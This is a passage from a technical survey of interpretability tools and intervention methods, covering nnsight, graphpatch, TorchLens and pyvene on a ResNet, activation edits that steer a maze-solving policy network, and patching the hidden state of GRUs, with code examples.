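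Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the 2024 version of nnsight around what they call an intervention graph. Each operation in the user's code block acted on a placeholder instead of a real activation and added a node to the graph. nnsight ran the graph together with the model only after the block had ended. Edges called getters carried values out of the model into the user's calculation, and edges called setters carried the results back. An intervention was valid only if these edges created no loop. For instance, a user couldn't use a value from layer 8 to change layer 2 in the same run, because layer 8 depends on layer 2.

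The graph let researchers share models. nnsight could write it as a JSON text file and send it to NDIF's servers, where the model was already in memory. Garcon, Anthropic's internal system, let researchers run arbitrary code inside the model, which made it unsafe for two people to share one copy. With graphs, many users could work on the same copy because the server only had to merge their operations with its own. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted to close the gap between the models researchers studied and the much better open models available. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.

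While a recorded graph is being built, the activations don't exist yet, so an ordinary `if` statement can't check whether one of them is positive. The model's own steps in the graph also corresponded to PyTorch modules, so the addition in a ResNet block was as hard to reach as it was with hooks.

By version 0.6.2, the developers had replaced this design. NDIF's *nnsight*, the package description for that version, sets out how a trace now works:

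1. nnsight reads the text of the code in the block and skips over it.
2. It runs this code in a separate thread, alongside the model.
3. When the code asks for a module's input or output, the thread stops and waits.
4. When the model reaches that module, a hook passes the real array to the waiting thread. The user's code can change it before the model continues.

The user can now print activations, test them with `if` and pass them to any Python function, but the code must access values in the order in which the model computes them. Accessing layer 5 before layer 2 would have been harmless under the rule against loops. In the threaded version, layer 2 has already finished by the time the code tries to access it, so nnsight stops with an error. According to the same description, code placed after an open-ended loop over generation steps never runs, because the thread keeps waiting for another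 step.

The newer design also includes source tracing, which reaches inside modules. When a user asks for a module's `.source`, nnsight rewrites its `forward()` function so that the operations in it become accessible one by one, each with a name and a number. In NDIF's example, a call to `self.c_proj` inside GPT-2's attention code appears as `self_c_proj_0`. By the same pattern, the two ReLU calls in a ResNet block should be `self_relu_0` and `self_relu_1`, so the ablation takes a few lines:

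```python
from nnsight import NNsight
net = NNsight(model)

with net.trace(image):
    net.layer1[0].source.self_relu_1.input[:, 3] = avg[3]
    ablated = net.output.save()
```

No counter is necessary because the two calls have different names. The code still takes the sum as the input to the ReLU, which is safer than looking for the addition itself because the operations in NDIF's example are all function calls and `+=` is not. Printing `net.layer1[0].source` shows the available names. A researcher who wants to keep the sum must still copy it before saving it, because nnsight provides the original array and the ReLU then overwrites it.

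The current version of NDIF's *nnsight* is 0.8.4, from November 2026. Its package description presents the same idea more simply, as ordinary Python that runs interleaved with the model's computation. The developers write that it works with any PyTorch module, and they provide ready-made wrappers for Hugging Face language models, image-generating diffusion models and vLLM. A ResNet needs only the general wrapper in the code above.

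### graphpatch: the addition as a node

graphpatch approaches the problem from the model's side. Its developer wanted to reproduce a model-editing experiment on Llama that depended on the product of two arrays inside an MLP. No module returned that product. It happened to be the input to a module named `down_proj`, so a hook could catch it, but only because of how Llama's programmers had arranged their code.

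graphpatch removes this dependence by compiling the model into a graph of operations before the experiment starts. PyTorch includes a format for such graphs, called torch.fx, in which every step is a node that lists the nodes it takes its inputs from. The ResNet block becomes a chain of seven steps: convolution, normalization, ReLU, convolution, normalization, addition and ReLU. The two ReLU calls are separate nodes, and so is the addition. The user prints the graph to find the addition's name, then passes graphpatch that name together with a patch, such as one that writes zeros into a chosen slice. graphpatch runs the graph and substitutes the new value at that node.

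When a researcher replaces a node's value with graphpatch, every later step that reads the node receives the new value, whether or not that step is a module. Adding a pass-through module such as HookPoint by hand has the same effect, but graphpatch doesn't require the researcher to edit the model's code.

Patches can also target ordinary outputs. For example, when a patch sets Llama's score for the token "Paris" to zero, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower, located in" with "the heart of the French capital" instead.

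Compilation is the weak point, because a graph describes one fixed sequence of steps, while a Python function can choose its steps as it runs. BasicBlock makes one such choice, whether to resize `identity`, but it depends only on how torchvision built the block, so the compiler can resolve it in advance. In a network that stops early when its confidence is high enough, the choice depends on the image. The compiler can't resolve that choice in advance, so it must either leave that part of the model uncompiled or record a sequence of steps that is wrong for some images.

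### TorchLens: a log of every operation

According to SourcePulse's *torchlens by johnmarktaylor91*, a third-party summary of the project, TorchLens wraps PyTorch's functions and intercepts each operation as it runs. When the block reaches `out += identity`, Python calls the wrapped addition function. TorchLens records the operation, its result and the earlier results that went into it, so the addition gets its own entry between the second normalization and the second ReLU.

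A log of a run records which branch the model took, so it works for the early-stopping network. SourcePulse names support for recurrent structures and dynamic control flow as the main advantage over tools that analyse a fixed graph. But the log is valid for only one input. On the next image, the network may stop at a different layer, and the entry the researcher wanted may not exist.

Recording the output of every step takes a lot of memory. In ResNet-18's first block, each output is an array of about 0.8 megabytes at 4 bytes per number, so recording all seven steps takes 5.6 megabytes per image. For a batch of 256 images, that is about 1.4 gigabytes for this block alone. A hook that copies only the sum uses a seventh of that.

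TorchLens includes a validation procedure to check that in-place operations haven't corrupted the many arrays it stores. The procedure repeats each operation on its stored inputs and compares the result with the stored output. In the example above, the stored inputs of the addition should be −5 and 2, which add up to the stored sum of −3. If the ReLU had overwritten the record of `bn2`, the inputs would be 0 and 2, and the check would fail because their sum is 2. The procedure also replaces stored inputs with other values and checks that the result changes, which catches cases where TorchLens has linked an operation to the wrong inputs. No other tool discussed here tests its own records this thoroughly. The procedure tests only these records, so it doesn't show that an intervention had the intended effect.

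TorchLens began as a tool for extracting and drawing activations, and for most of its history a researcher who wanted to change the sum needed another tool. A summary on SourcePulse, an outside site, now also credits it with "real-time manipulation of model behavior", but this is weak evidence of how well it works on an in-place addition. Before relying on it, a researcher could overwrite the sum with an extreme value, do the same with the pre-hook above, and compare the outputs, which should match exactly.

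### Models as data, and models with many inputs

Penzai avoids the problem by requiring a different kind of model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list it as the counterpart of such tools for JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. A Penzai model is a nested data structure in which each step is an object that the user can select, replace or surround with new steps. The skip connection is also an object, so the sum it produces already has a place in the structure. An intervention produces an edited copy of the model and leaves the original unchanged, and JAX arrays can't be changed in place, so a saved value stays as it was. But torchvision's ResNet is a PyTorch model, so someone would have to rebuild it from Penzai's parts and convert its weights, with the same risk of small differences that HookedTransformer's users accepted.

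TDHook supports models with several inputs and outputs, whereas many tools are designed for models with one of each. A game-playing agent, for example, may take an image and a score and return both an action and an estimate of how well it is doing. TDHook builds on TensorDict, a PyTorch structure that holds several arrays under names the user chooses, so each input, output and saved activation can be referred to by name. Inside a module it depends on hooks, so like the other tools it has to access the ResNet sum at the ReLU.

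### What none of the tools can reach

All the PyTorch tools need the model to run as ordinary Python at least once. Hooks run when Python calls a module, and TorchLens records an entry when Python calls a function. Many users speed up their models with `torch.compile`, which translates the Python code into optimised GPU routines. A hook added after compilation may not run at all. The compiler will also usually merge simple operations on individual numbers, such as normalization, addition and ReLU, into one fused kernel. The processor then holds the −3 in the example only for an instant and never writes it to memory. graphpatch's own compilation does not have this effect, because it keeps the operations separate.

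With a ResNet, researchers can easily avoid this problem by running the experiments on the uncompiled model, which torchvision provides as plain Python.

The block contains a fused computation even without compilation. Each number that `conv2` produces in the first block is the sum of 576 products, 9 for each of 64 input channels. The GPU adds them in a single routine, and none of these tools can show or change a partial sum. A researcher who wants to know how much input channel 7 contributes to output channel 3 has to use the weights to compute it separately. This is straightforward because convolution is linear. Recovering the intermediate values takes much more work when a fused kernel carries out a long sequence of dependent steps.

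If an input image causes the model to skip a module, a hook on that module does not run and raises no error. Code in an nnsight trace that waits for the module's value also fails, because it never receives the value, but the researcher is likely to notice this.

### What the tools cost in time

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the speed of four libraries (pyvene, nnsight, TransformerLens and baukit) on a computer with four H100 GPUs. They measured how many seconds each took to load a language model and to do activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts. baukit is a set of utilities that make hooks more convenient.

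| Library | GPT-2 XL: load | GPT-2 XL: patch | Gemma-7B: load | Gemma-7B: patch | Llama-3.1-8B: load | Llama-3.1-8B: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 0.073 | 6.1 | 0.220 | 4.5 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 0.074 | 6.3 | 0.222 | 5.7 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 0.205 | 21.6 | 0.208 | 20.6 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 0.073 | 6.4 | 0.227 | 6.0 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the weights. Patching times were nearly the same for all four tools, except for TransformerLens on GPT-2 XL. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers with their own hardware should choose by features and ease of use, which seems right for models of this size.

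The figures are less informative about the ResNet. They describe nnsight's old graph design, which has since been replaced by threads. Each library also adds some fixed work in Python for each intervention. This work is negligible next to a model with 8 billion weights, but it would take up a larger share of each run on ResNet-18, which has about 700 times fewer. The comparison also omits TorchLens, which does such work for every operation, and graphpatch, which has to compile the model first. A researcher who plans to run a million images through a small network would do well to time a few hundred first.

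Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that running an experiment remotely on NDIF added a roughly constant delay, regardless of model size, and saved time overall for models with about 3 billion weights or more. ResNet-18's weights fill a 45-megabyte file, so there is little reason to run it remotely.

### Names that don't carry over

All of these tools can reach the sum, but someone must first read torchvision's code to find out that it is the input to the second ReLU call and that the first block is at `layer1[0]`. Neither nnsight nor pyvene includes this information, whereas TransformerLens has the equivalent built in.

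A hook written for ResNet-18 can change the wrong value even in another torchvision ResNet. ResNet-50 uses a different block, Bottleneck, which has three convolutions and calls its ReLU three times. `model.layer1[0].relu` exists in both models, so the hook from ResNet-18 attaches to ResNet-50 without an error. It then changes the input to the second ReLU call, which in ResNet-50 is the output of a normalization layer in the middle of the block. That array has 64 channels, like the sum in ResNet-18, so a shape check wouldn't catch the mistake. The sum in ResNet-50 has 256 channels and goes into the third call. The nnsight code fails in the same way until the user changes `self_relu_1` to `self_relu_2`.

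Users can reduce this work by passing nnsight a dictionary that renames a model's modules. nnterp's *advanced features* explains how nnterp uses this renaming to give different Transformers common module names. Users could do the same for the blocks of torchvision's image models.

Common names would still identify only positions in a network, not what the channels there respond to. torchvision offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50, from an older and a newer training recipe, which classify 76.1% and 80.9% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The two networks have identical code and module names, but what each filter responds to depends on the training run. Channel 3 of a given sum may react to fur in one network and to straight edges in the other. A researcher who finds out what a channel does in the first network has to repeat the experiment to learn what it does in the second.

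## A maze-solving convolutional network: changing channels and positions

A module path such as `layer1[0]` identifies an array of channels, but only experiments can show what each channel responds to. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran such experiments on a policy network, a network that chooses actions. It moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. They found channels that track the position of the cheese, and they could often send the mouse somewhere else by changing a single number in one of those channels.

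### The network and its two goals

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The network receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the maze and returns probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and do nothing. It has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture.

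During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 mazes in which the paths to these two goals fork, at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice isn't random. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which shouldn't matter because the mouse has to walk around walls. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and Mini and colleagues are more cautious about its influence than about that of walking distance.

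### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The experiments change activations about halfway through the network, at a layer with 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations (32,768 in total). These activations are the sums at the end of a residual block. Unlike torchvision's ResNet, the network has a module for this addition, so an ordinary hook can access them.

When the researchers moved the cheese around a maze, the positive activations in channel 55 moved with it. They looked through all 128 channels and picked out 11 that behaved this way. They then tested the 11 by activation patching, running the network on a second maze and copying these channels' activations into the run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, copying them from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should change nothing.

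Across 200 mazes, copying the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

A second measure gave weaker support. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes, and repeated the test with 11 other channels chosen at random:

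| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese made a clear difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But 0.88% is a lot for channels that supposedly carry only that position, and it is more than the random channels produced. Mini and colleagues suspect that the channels they picked have a large influence on the actions in general. The average also includes many squares where the mouse should move the same way wherever the cheese is, which probably hides some of the effect.

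### Writing one number into the map

The researchers next set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the cell corresponding to a square of their choice. Real cheese produces a value of about 0.6. Monte MacDiarmid, a co-author, wrote the team's hooking code and published a small library of such tools. MacDiarmid (2023), in *CircRL*, describes its hooks as simple, safe wrappers around PyTorch's forward hooks, for saving activations, patching them or running any other function. In plain PyTorch, the edit would look roughly like this:

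```python
def cell(x, y):            # maze square, from the bottom left
    return int((24.5 - y) * 16 / 25), int((x + 0.5) * 16 / 25)

row, col = cell(20, 20)    # row 2, column 13

def retarget(module, args, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, 55, row, col] = 5.5
    return output

layer = model.embedder.block2.res1.resadd
handle = layer.register_forward_hook(retarget)
```

The hook stays attached for the whole walk because the network runs again for every move. The function `cell` is needed because the maze has 25 by 25 squares while the channel has only 16 by 16 cells, and because image rows are numbered from the top while the maze squares here are numbered from the bottom. Each cell is about 1.6 squares wide, so the edit can only mark an approximate target.

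The mouse often went to the marked region and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps on the shortest path to the target. For two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to 1.0. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese.

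These probabilities are per step, so the chance of following a whole path is much lower. If every step of a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the mouse walks the path without a detour only 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 only 2.6%. It may still arrive more often than that, since it can take a wrong step and come back.

The edit worked best for targets near the path from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top right corner, and got worse with distance from that path. Over 100 mazes, editing seven of the channels raised the path probability at every distance, so the edit had some effect even where it usually failed. Copying the channels from a maze with cheese at the bottom right mostly sent the mouse to the top right anyway. Another study of the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, suggests a possible reason. Many channels in the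 last convolutional layer signal a direction to move in, and when the cheese is outside the top right region, they often indicate the way to the corner rather than to the cheese.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier blog post by the team (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), suggested from one example that larger mazes were easier to control. The measurements in the paper showed that larger mazes were harder to control. The researchers had also tuned the size of the edit by hand on one maze, choosing 5.5.

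A reader of the post asked why the team called channel 55 part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. One reply was that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing its motivation. The experiment can't distinguish these readings, because under both the mouse should go to the position where the activation was set. The results can be explained by the narrower claim that later layers use the channel as a position signal.

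### Subtracting the cheese

The team also steered the network with a vector. They ran the network with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracted the second run's 32,768 activations from the first run's. If a layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, this "cheese vector" would be (1, 1).

Subtracting the vector in the run that produced it restores the cheese-free activations exactly, so a meaningful test has to come after the mouse has moved and the activations have changed. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Turner and colleagues report that random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the vector does something more specific than damage the network. Adding the vector had almost no effect,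 perhaps because the network already detects the cheese well enough.

The vector seems to hide cheese at one location. Mini and colleagues found that it worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. But in a few mazes, subtracting the vector didn't have the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, so this explanation is incomplete.

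A second vector, the top-right vector, came from comparing each maze with a version in which an open path reached farther into the top right. Adding it drew the mouse towards that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects.

### From tokens to cells

Researchers usually intervene on a Transformer language model at a chosen layer and token, but in a convolutional layer the natural unit is one channel at one grid cell. Filters use the same weights at every position, so when an object moves by a multiple of the grid spacing, the response moves with it, at least away from the edges. This is why writing a number into another cell of channel 55 can act like putting cheese at that cell.

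Attention can bring in information from a distant token in a single layer, while a convolution uses only nearby cells. An activation's receptive field, the part of the picture that can influence it, therefore grows with each layer. One 3 by 3 filter covers 3 pixels across, and a second extends this to 5. After the network halves the resolution, neighbouring cells are two pixels apart, so each further 3 by 3 filter adds 4 pixels instead of 2.

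The maze network uses a standard design called IMPALA, with 3 by 3 filters. By the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, it has halved the resolution twice, and the receptive field is

1 + (2 + 2) + (5 × 4 + 4) + (2 × 8) = 45 pixels across.

The three brackets cover the layers at full, half and quarter resolution, and the second number in each of the first two brackets comes from the halving step. Since the picture is 64 pixels wide, a cell in channel 55 can depend on about 18 of the maze's 25 squares in each direction. It can therefore be affected by walls some distance from the cheese, which may be why copying the channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place still changed some actions.

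Setting a channel to zero can shift the next layer's output as well as remove information about the image. Batch normalization centres each channel on a learned number, β. Suppose β is 2 and the next layer applies a 3 by 3 filter to the channel, with all weights equal to 0.5. Setting the channel to zero lowers the filter's average sum by 9 × 0.5 × 2 = 9 at nearly every position. Replacing the channel with its average avoids this shift. Setting only one region to zero can cause another problem. Convolutional layers commonly pad the borders of an image with zeros, so the next filter may respond to the region as if it were the edge of the image.

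### When the object has moved

Activation patching normally copies a value to the same place in another run. With images, that place may show something else. Suppose one channel responds to dogs, and consider a single row of five cells. In the clean image, a dog is at cell 2. In the corrupted image, a cat is at cell 4 and activates the channel weakly. If the dog score is the sum of the row, the possible patches give these results:

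| Run | Cells 1 to 5 | Dog score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch cell 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Patch the whole channel | 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Patch cells 2 to 4 | 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Patch the clean row, shifted by two cells | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 | 5 | 1 |

The researcher who patches cell 4 wants to turn the cat into a dog but copies the background beside the dog. Because the recovery is negative, the channel seems to work against the answer "dog", although the channel is the only evidence for that answer.

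The last three patches all restore the score, but they are different experiments. Patching the whole channel puts the dog signal at cell 2, where the other channels still represent whatever is next to the cat. This suits the maze experiments, which test position information. Patching a region across all channels keeps the dog's features together but also copies the grass around it, so any effect may come from the grass. Shifting the map puts the dog where the cat was, but the shift must be a whole number of cells. If each cell is 32 pixels wide, the map can be shifted to match a displacement of 64 pixels, which is two cells, but not 48 pixels, which is one and a half.

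It is often easier to choose two images in which nothing moves. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, pair each image with a copy from which they have removed one visual cue, such as the water behind a bird. At each layer in turn, they replace only the cells where the cue was with those from the copy, and compute

W = (original score − patched score) / (original score − score without the cue).

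This is the recovery formula in the opposite direction. A W of 1 means the patch removes the cue's whole effect on the score, and a W of 0 means it removes none of it. They also measure what share of the difference between the two runs lies inside the cue's original area.

That share falls first, as later layers spread the cue's influence to neighbouring cells, while W remains high. Deeper in the network, W falls too, because enough of the influence has left the original area. Wang and Lu call this "evidence lock-in", though they acknowledge that the name overstates the finding. Replacing every cell of the layer would give a W of 1 by construction, so the cue's effect can still be removed, but not from its original place. If patching a small region of a deep layer has no effect, it is worth trying a larger region before concluding that the layer ignores the object.

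### Earlier edits: GAN Dissection and InceptionV1

Researchers were changing channels at chosen positions well before the maze study. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks, which produce pictures from random numbers. They looked for channels whose active area matched one kind of object in the picture, such as trees. Setting the tree channels to zero removed trees from pictures of churches, and the network filled in what might have stood behind them. They could insert a door by setting 20 channels to a high value at a single position. This worked on a building but not in the sky, so the effect of the edit depended on the surrounding activations, as it later did in the maze network.

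The circuits project focused on the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a car detector that combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its filter has positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so the spatial layout of a car is visible in the weights. Researchers on the project later tested their account of how the network detects curves by writing the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand. Because filters are shared across positions, changing their weights affects every position in every image. Weight edits can therefore test what a channel computes, but they can't move an object to one chosen place as an activation edit can.

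Many channels respond to several unrelated things, which made the project more difficult. Researchers now often address this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies one to the later layers of InceptionV1 and finds that the features in each parallel branch with 5 by 5 filters specialise in related content.

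To find out whether a classifier uses such a feature, researchers have to remove it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, by comparing the effect of removing a feature only at its most active cell with that of removing it at all 49 cells of the final 7 by 7 grid. One control removes a random feature. Another runs the activations through the autoencoder without removing anything, since the autoencoder's own errors can change the answer. Because the network averages over the 49 cells after this step, removing a feature at one cell changes the average by only a forty-ninth of the change at that cell, so a weak effect there doesn't mean the feature is unimportant.

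Circuit discovery, the search for a small set of connections that accounts for a behaviour, can be much coarser than changing individual channels or positions. An example in the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats each layer of a convolutional autoencoder as one part and uses zeros as the replacement values, so it can't identify a channel or a position.

### Channels shared between several targets

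A follow-up to the maze study, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, summarizes a University of Cape Town master's thesis on a smaller network with five convolutional layers. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, which shows that a network doesn't have to give its target separate channels.

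In a test maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. The student found no way to predict which object a given offset would make the agent choose.

In a second experiment, one channel in that layer had strongly negative values in areas the agent still had to visit. Its average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. When the student set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Zero marked an area as finished, so it was far from a neutral value here. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of any chosen arm, whichever object was there.

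The student also trained sparse autoencoders on two layers to check whether the shared channels contained separate features for each object. The agent performed almost as well as before, or slightly better, when it ran on the autoencoders' output, but their features were shared between objects in the same way. Changing a single cell could redirect this agent too, though usually only with values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The value of 5.5 used in channel 55 is also extreme, about nine times what real cheese produces. Both edits show how the later layers respond to extreme values, which may differ from how they normally choose a target. Setting an area to zero is better evidence because the network produces such values itself during an episode.

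## Recurrent networks: a GRU and a Sokoban-playing agent

The maze network has no memory, so a hook affects it only while the hook is attached. In a recurrent network, the hidden state can carry a change made at one step into the output many steps later. The researcher therefore has to choose when to intervene as well as where, and whether to intervene once or repeatedly.

### Choosing the time step

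The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a common recurrent layer. When a model calls it once per time step, a researcher needs a step counter to patch a single state. The researcher can write the counter by hand or use a tool that has one built in, such as pyvene.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a GRU with a state of 32 numbers processes two random sequences of ten steps. The intervention links step 6 of the source sequence to step 3 of the base sequence:

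```python
pv_gru = pv.IntervenableModel({
    "component": "cell_output",
    "unit": "t",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention},
    model=gru)

outputs = pv_gru(
    base={"inputs_embeds": base},
    sources=[{"inputs_embeds": source}],
    unit_locations={"sources->base": (6, 3)})
```

With `"unit": "t"`, pyvene treats 6 and 3 as time steps. PyTorch calls the getter hook ten times during the source run, but the hook saves a state only at step 6. The setter hook likewise writes only at step 3 of the base run. The listing published by Wu and colleagues uses `ZeroIntervention`, which, judging by its name, would write zeros and ignore the source. The code above instead uses the intervention type that copies the source state.

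Copying the whole state doesn't show where in the state the network keeps anything. In a one-layer GRU, later steps receive only the state from earlier ones, so from step 4 onwards the patched run gives exactly the outputs that the network would give on a spliced sequence, made of the source up to step 6 and the base from step 4. The researcher could have run that sequence without any hook. Comparing the two runs is a good test of the tool, though. If they differ by more than rounding, the counter is probably off by one or wasn't reset to zero. To learn how the network stores information, the researcher has to patch only part of the state.

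### When the whole sequence is one call

PyTorch's ready-made layer, `torch.nn.GRU`, takes the whole sequence in one call and goes through the steps in compiled code, so a hook on it runs only once, after the last step. The hook receives an array with the states of all the steps. Overwriting step 3 in this array doesn't change the later states, because the layer has already computed them from the original state. The edit affects only the part of the model that takes the array as input, such as a classifier. PyTorch raises no error, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network discards the change immediately.

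For a single change, it is enough to split the sequence, because the layer accepts a starting state:

```python
_, source_h = gru(source[:, :7])   # steps 0 to 6
_, h = gru(base[:, :4])            # steps 0 to 3
h = h.clone()
h[..., :8] = source_h[..., :8]     # patch 8 of the 32 units
later, _ = gru(base[:, 4:], h)     # steps 4 to 9
```

This assumes that the layer expects the batch as the first dimension of its input. To intervene at many steps, it is easier to unroll the network, which means replacing the single call with a loop that computes one step at a time. PyTorch has a module for one step, `torch.nn.GRUCell`, which can use the same weights:

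```python
cell = torch.nn.GRUCell(gru.input_size, gru.hidden_size)
cell.weight_ih, cell.weight_hh = gru.weight_ih_l0, gru.weight_hh_l0
cell.bias_ih, cell.bias_hh = gru.bias_ih_l0, gru.bias_hh_l0

h = torch.zeros(len(base), gru.hidden_size)
for t in range(base.shape[1]):
    h = cell(base[:, t], h)
    h = intervene(h, t)            # any function of state and step
```

The loop is slower than the original layer, but it should produce the same states, up to rounding, when `intervene` changes nothing. This is worth checking before the first experiment. The loop still gives no access to the gates, the intermediate values that control how the state changes, because `GRUCell` computes them inside a single call. To change a gate, a researcher has to write out the layer's equations in Python.

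### How long a change lasts

The GRU updates each unit of its state by

h_t = (1 − z_t) n_t + z_t h_(t−1)

Here n_t is a candidate value that the layer computes from the current input and the previous state. The update gate z_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value stays. Suppose a researcher adds 1 to one unit, z_t is 0.9 at every step, and everything else is held fixed. After one step 90% of the change remains, and after ten steps about 35% does (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With z_t at 0.99, about 90% would remain after ten steps, and with z_t at 0.5, about 0.1%.

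In a real network, the candidate and the gate don't stay fixed, because both depend on the previous state. The changed value may lower z and vanish sooner, or it may alter the candidate so that the network writes the change into its state again. The gate values therefore give only a first estimate. Running the network with and without the change and subtracting the states at every later step is more reliable.

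The calculation also shows why one-off and sustained interventions are different experiments. The table gives the size of the change under the same assumptions, for three ways of making it:

| Intervention | At first | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 once | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Add 1 after every step | 1 | 1.90 | 4.69 | 6.86 | 10 |
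| Hold the unit at its original value plus 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers often steer language models by adding a vector at every step. In a recurrent network, these additions accumulate, so a strength that seems moderate can push the state far outside its normal range. Holding a unit at a fixed distance from its original value avoids the build-up, but it also prevents the network from correcting the value. If a sustained change alters the output and a one-off change doesn't, the network may use the unit but quickly restore its value. A researcher who tried only the one-off change could wrongly conclude that the unit has no role.

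### A memory that uses size instead of direction

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small GRUs that store several symbols along the same directions, at different magnitudes. Researchers who patch part of a state usually assume that each piece of information has its own place, such as a group of units or a direction, which is not true of these GRUs.

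Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to repeat a sequence. The network reads up to nine symbols, each drawn at random from a set of 30, and then a marker that signals the start of the repetition. After that, each symbol it produces becomes its next input. After training on a million such sequences, the smallest network repeated 95% of the test sequences without a mistake, and those with 128 units or more made almost no mistakes. All the information a network keeps about the sequence has to pass through its state at the end of the input, so they intervened on that state.

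They first looked for a separate subspace for each position, meaning a set of directions in the state that holds only the symbol at that position. A direction can be a single unit or a combination, such as the sum of two units. They therefore trained a rotation of the state and a rule that assigned each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. To test the result, they ran the network on two sequences, such as X d Y c and b 4 a 1, and copied the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the second run into the first. If the subspaces were correct, the network should output b d a c.

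This worked well for the largest networks and never for the smallest. Their second guess was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring symbols, which would let the network repeat a sequence by looking up the pair that starts with the symbol it has just produced. Swapping pairs worked for somewhat smaller networks, but also failed for networks with 48 or 64 units.

Csordás and colleagues then looked at the gates. In the network with 1,024 units, groups of units abruptly stopped accepting new input at different positions, so each group held its own symbol. In the network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. (The paper swaps z and 1 − z in the GRU formula, so a closed gate is near 0 in its notation and near 1 in the formula above.)

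A toy version with two symbols shows how such a memory can work. Let A be the vector (1, 0), let B be (0, 1), and let the scales for the three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The network stores the sequence A B A as

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The first entry is larger, so the first output is A. The network then receives A as input and can subtract (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The second entry is now larger, so the next output is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the last output is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer before it can read the next.

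No direction in this state is specific to one position. The first coordinate, 1.01, combines the A in position 1 with the A in position 3, so replacing it changes both. To change only the second symbol to A, one has to add the difference between the two symbols, scaled for the second position: 0.1 × (1, −1) = (0.1, −0.1). The state becomes (1.11, 0), which the network would decode as A A A.

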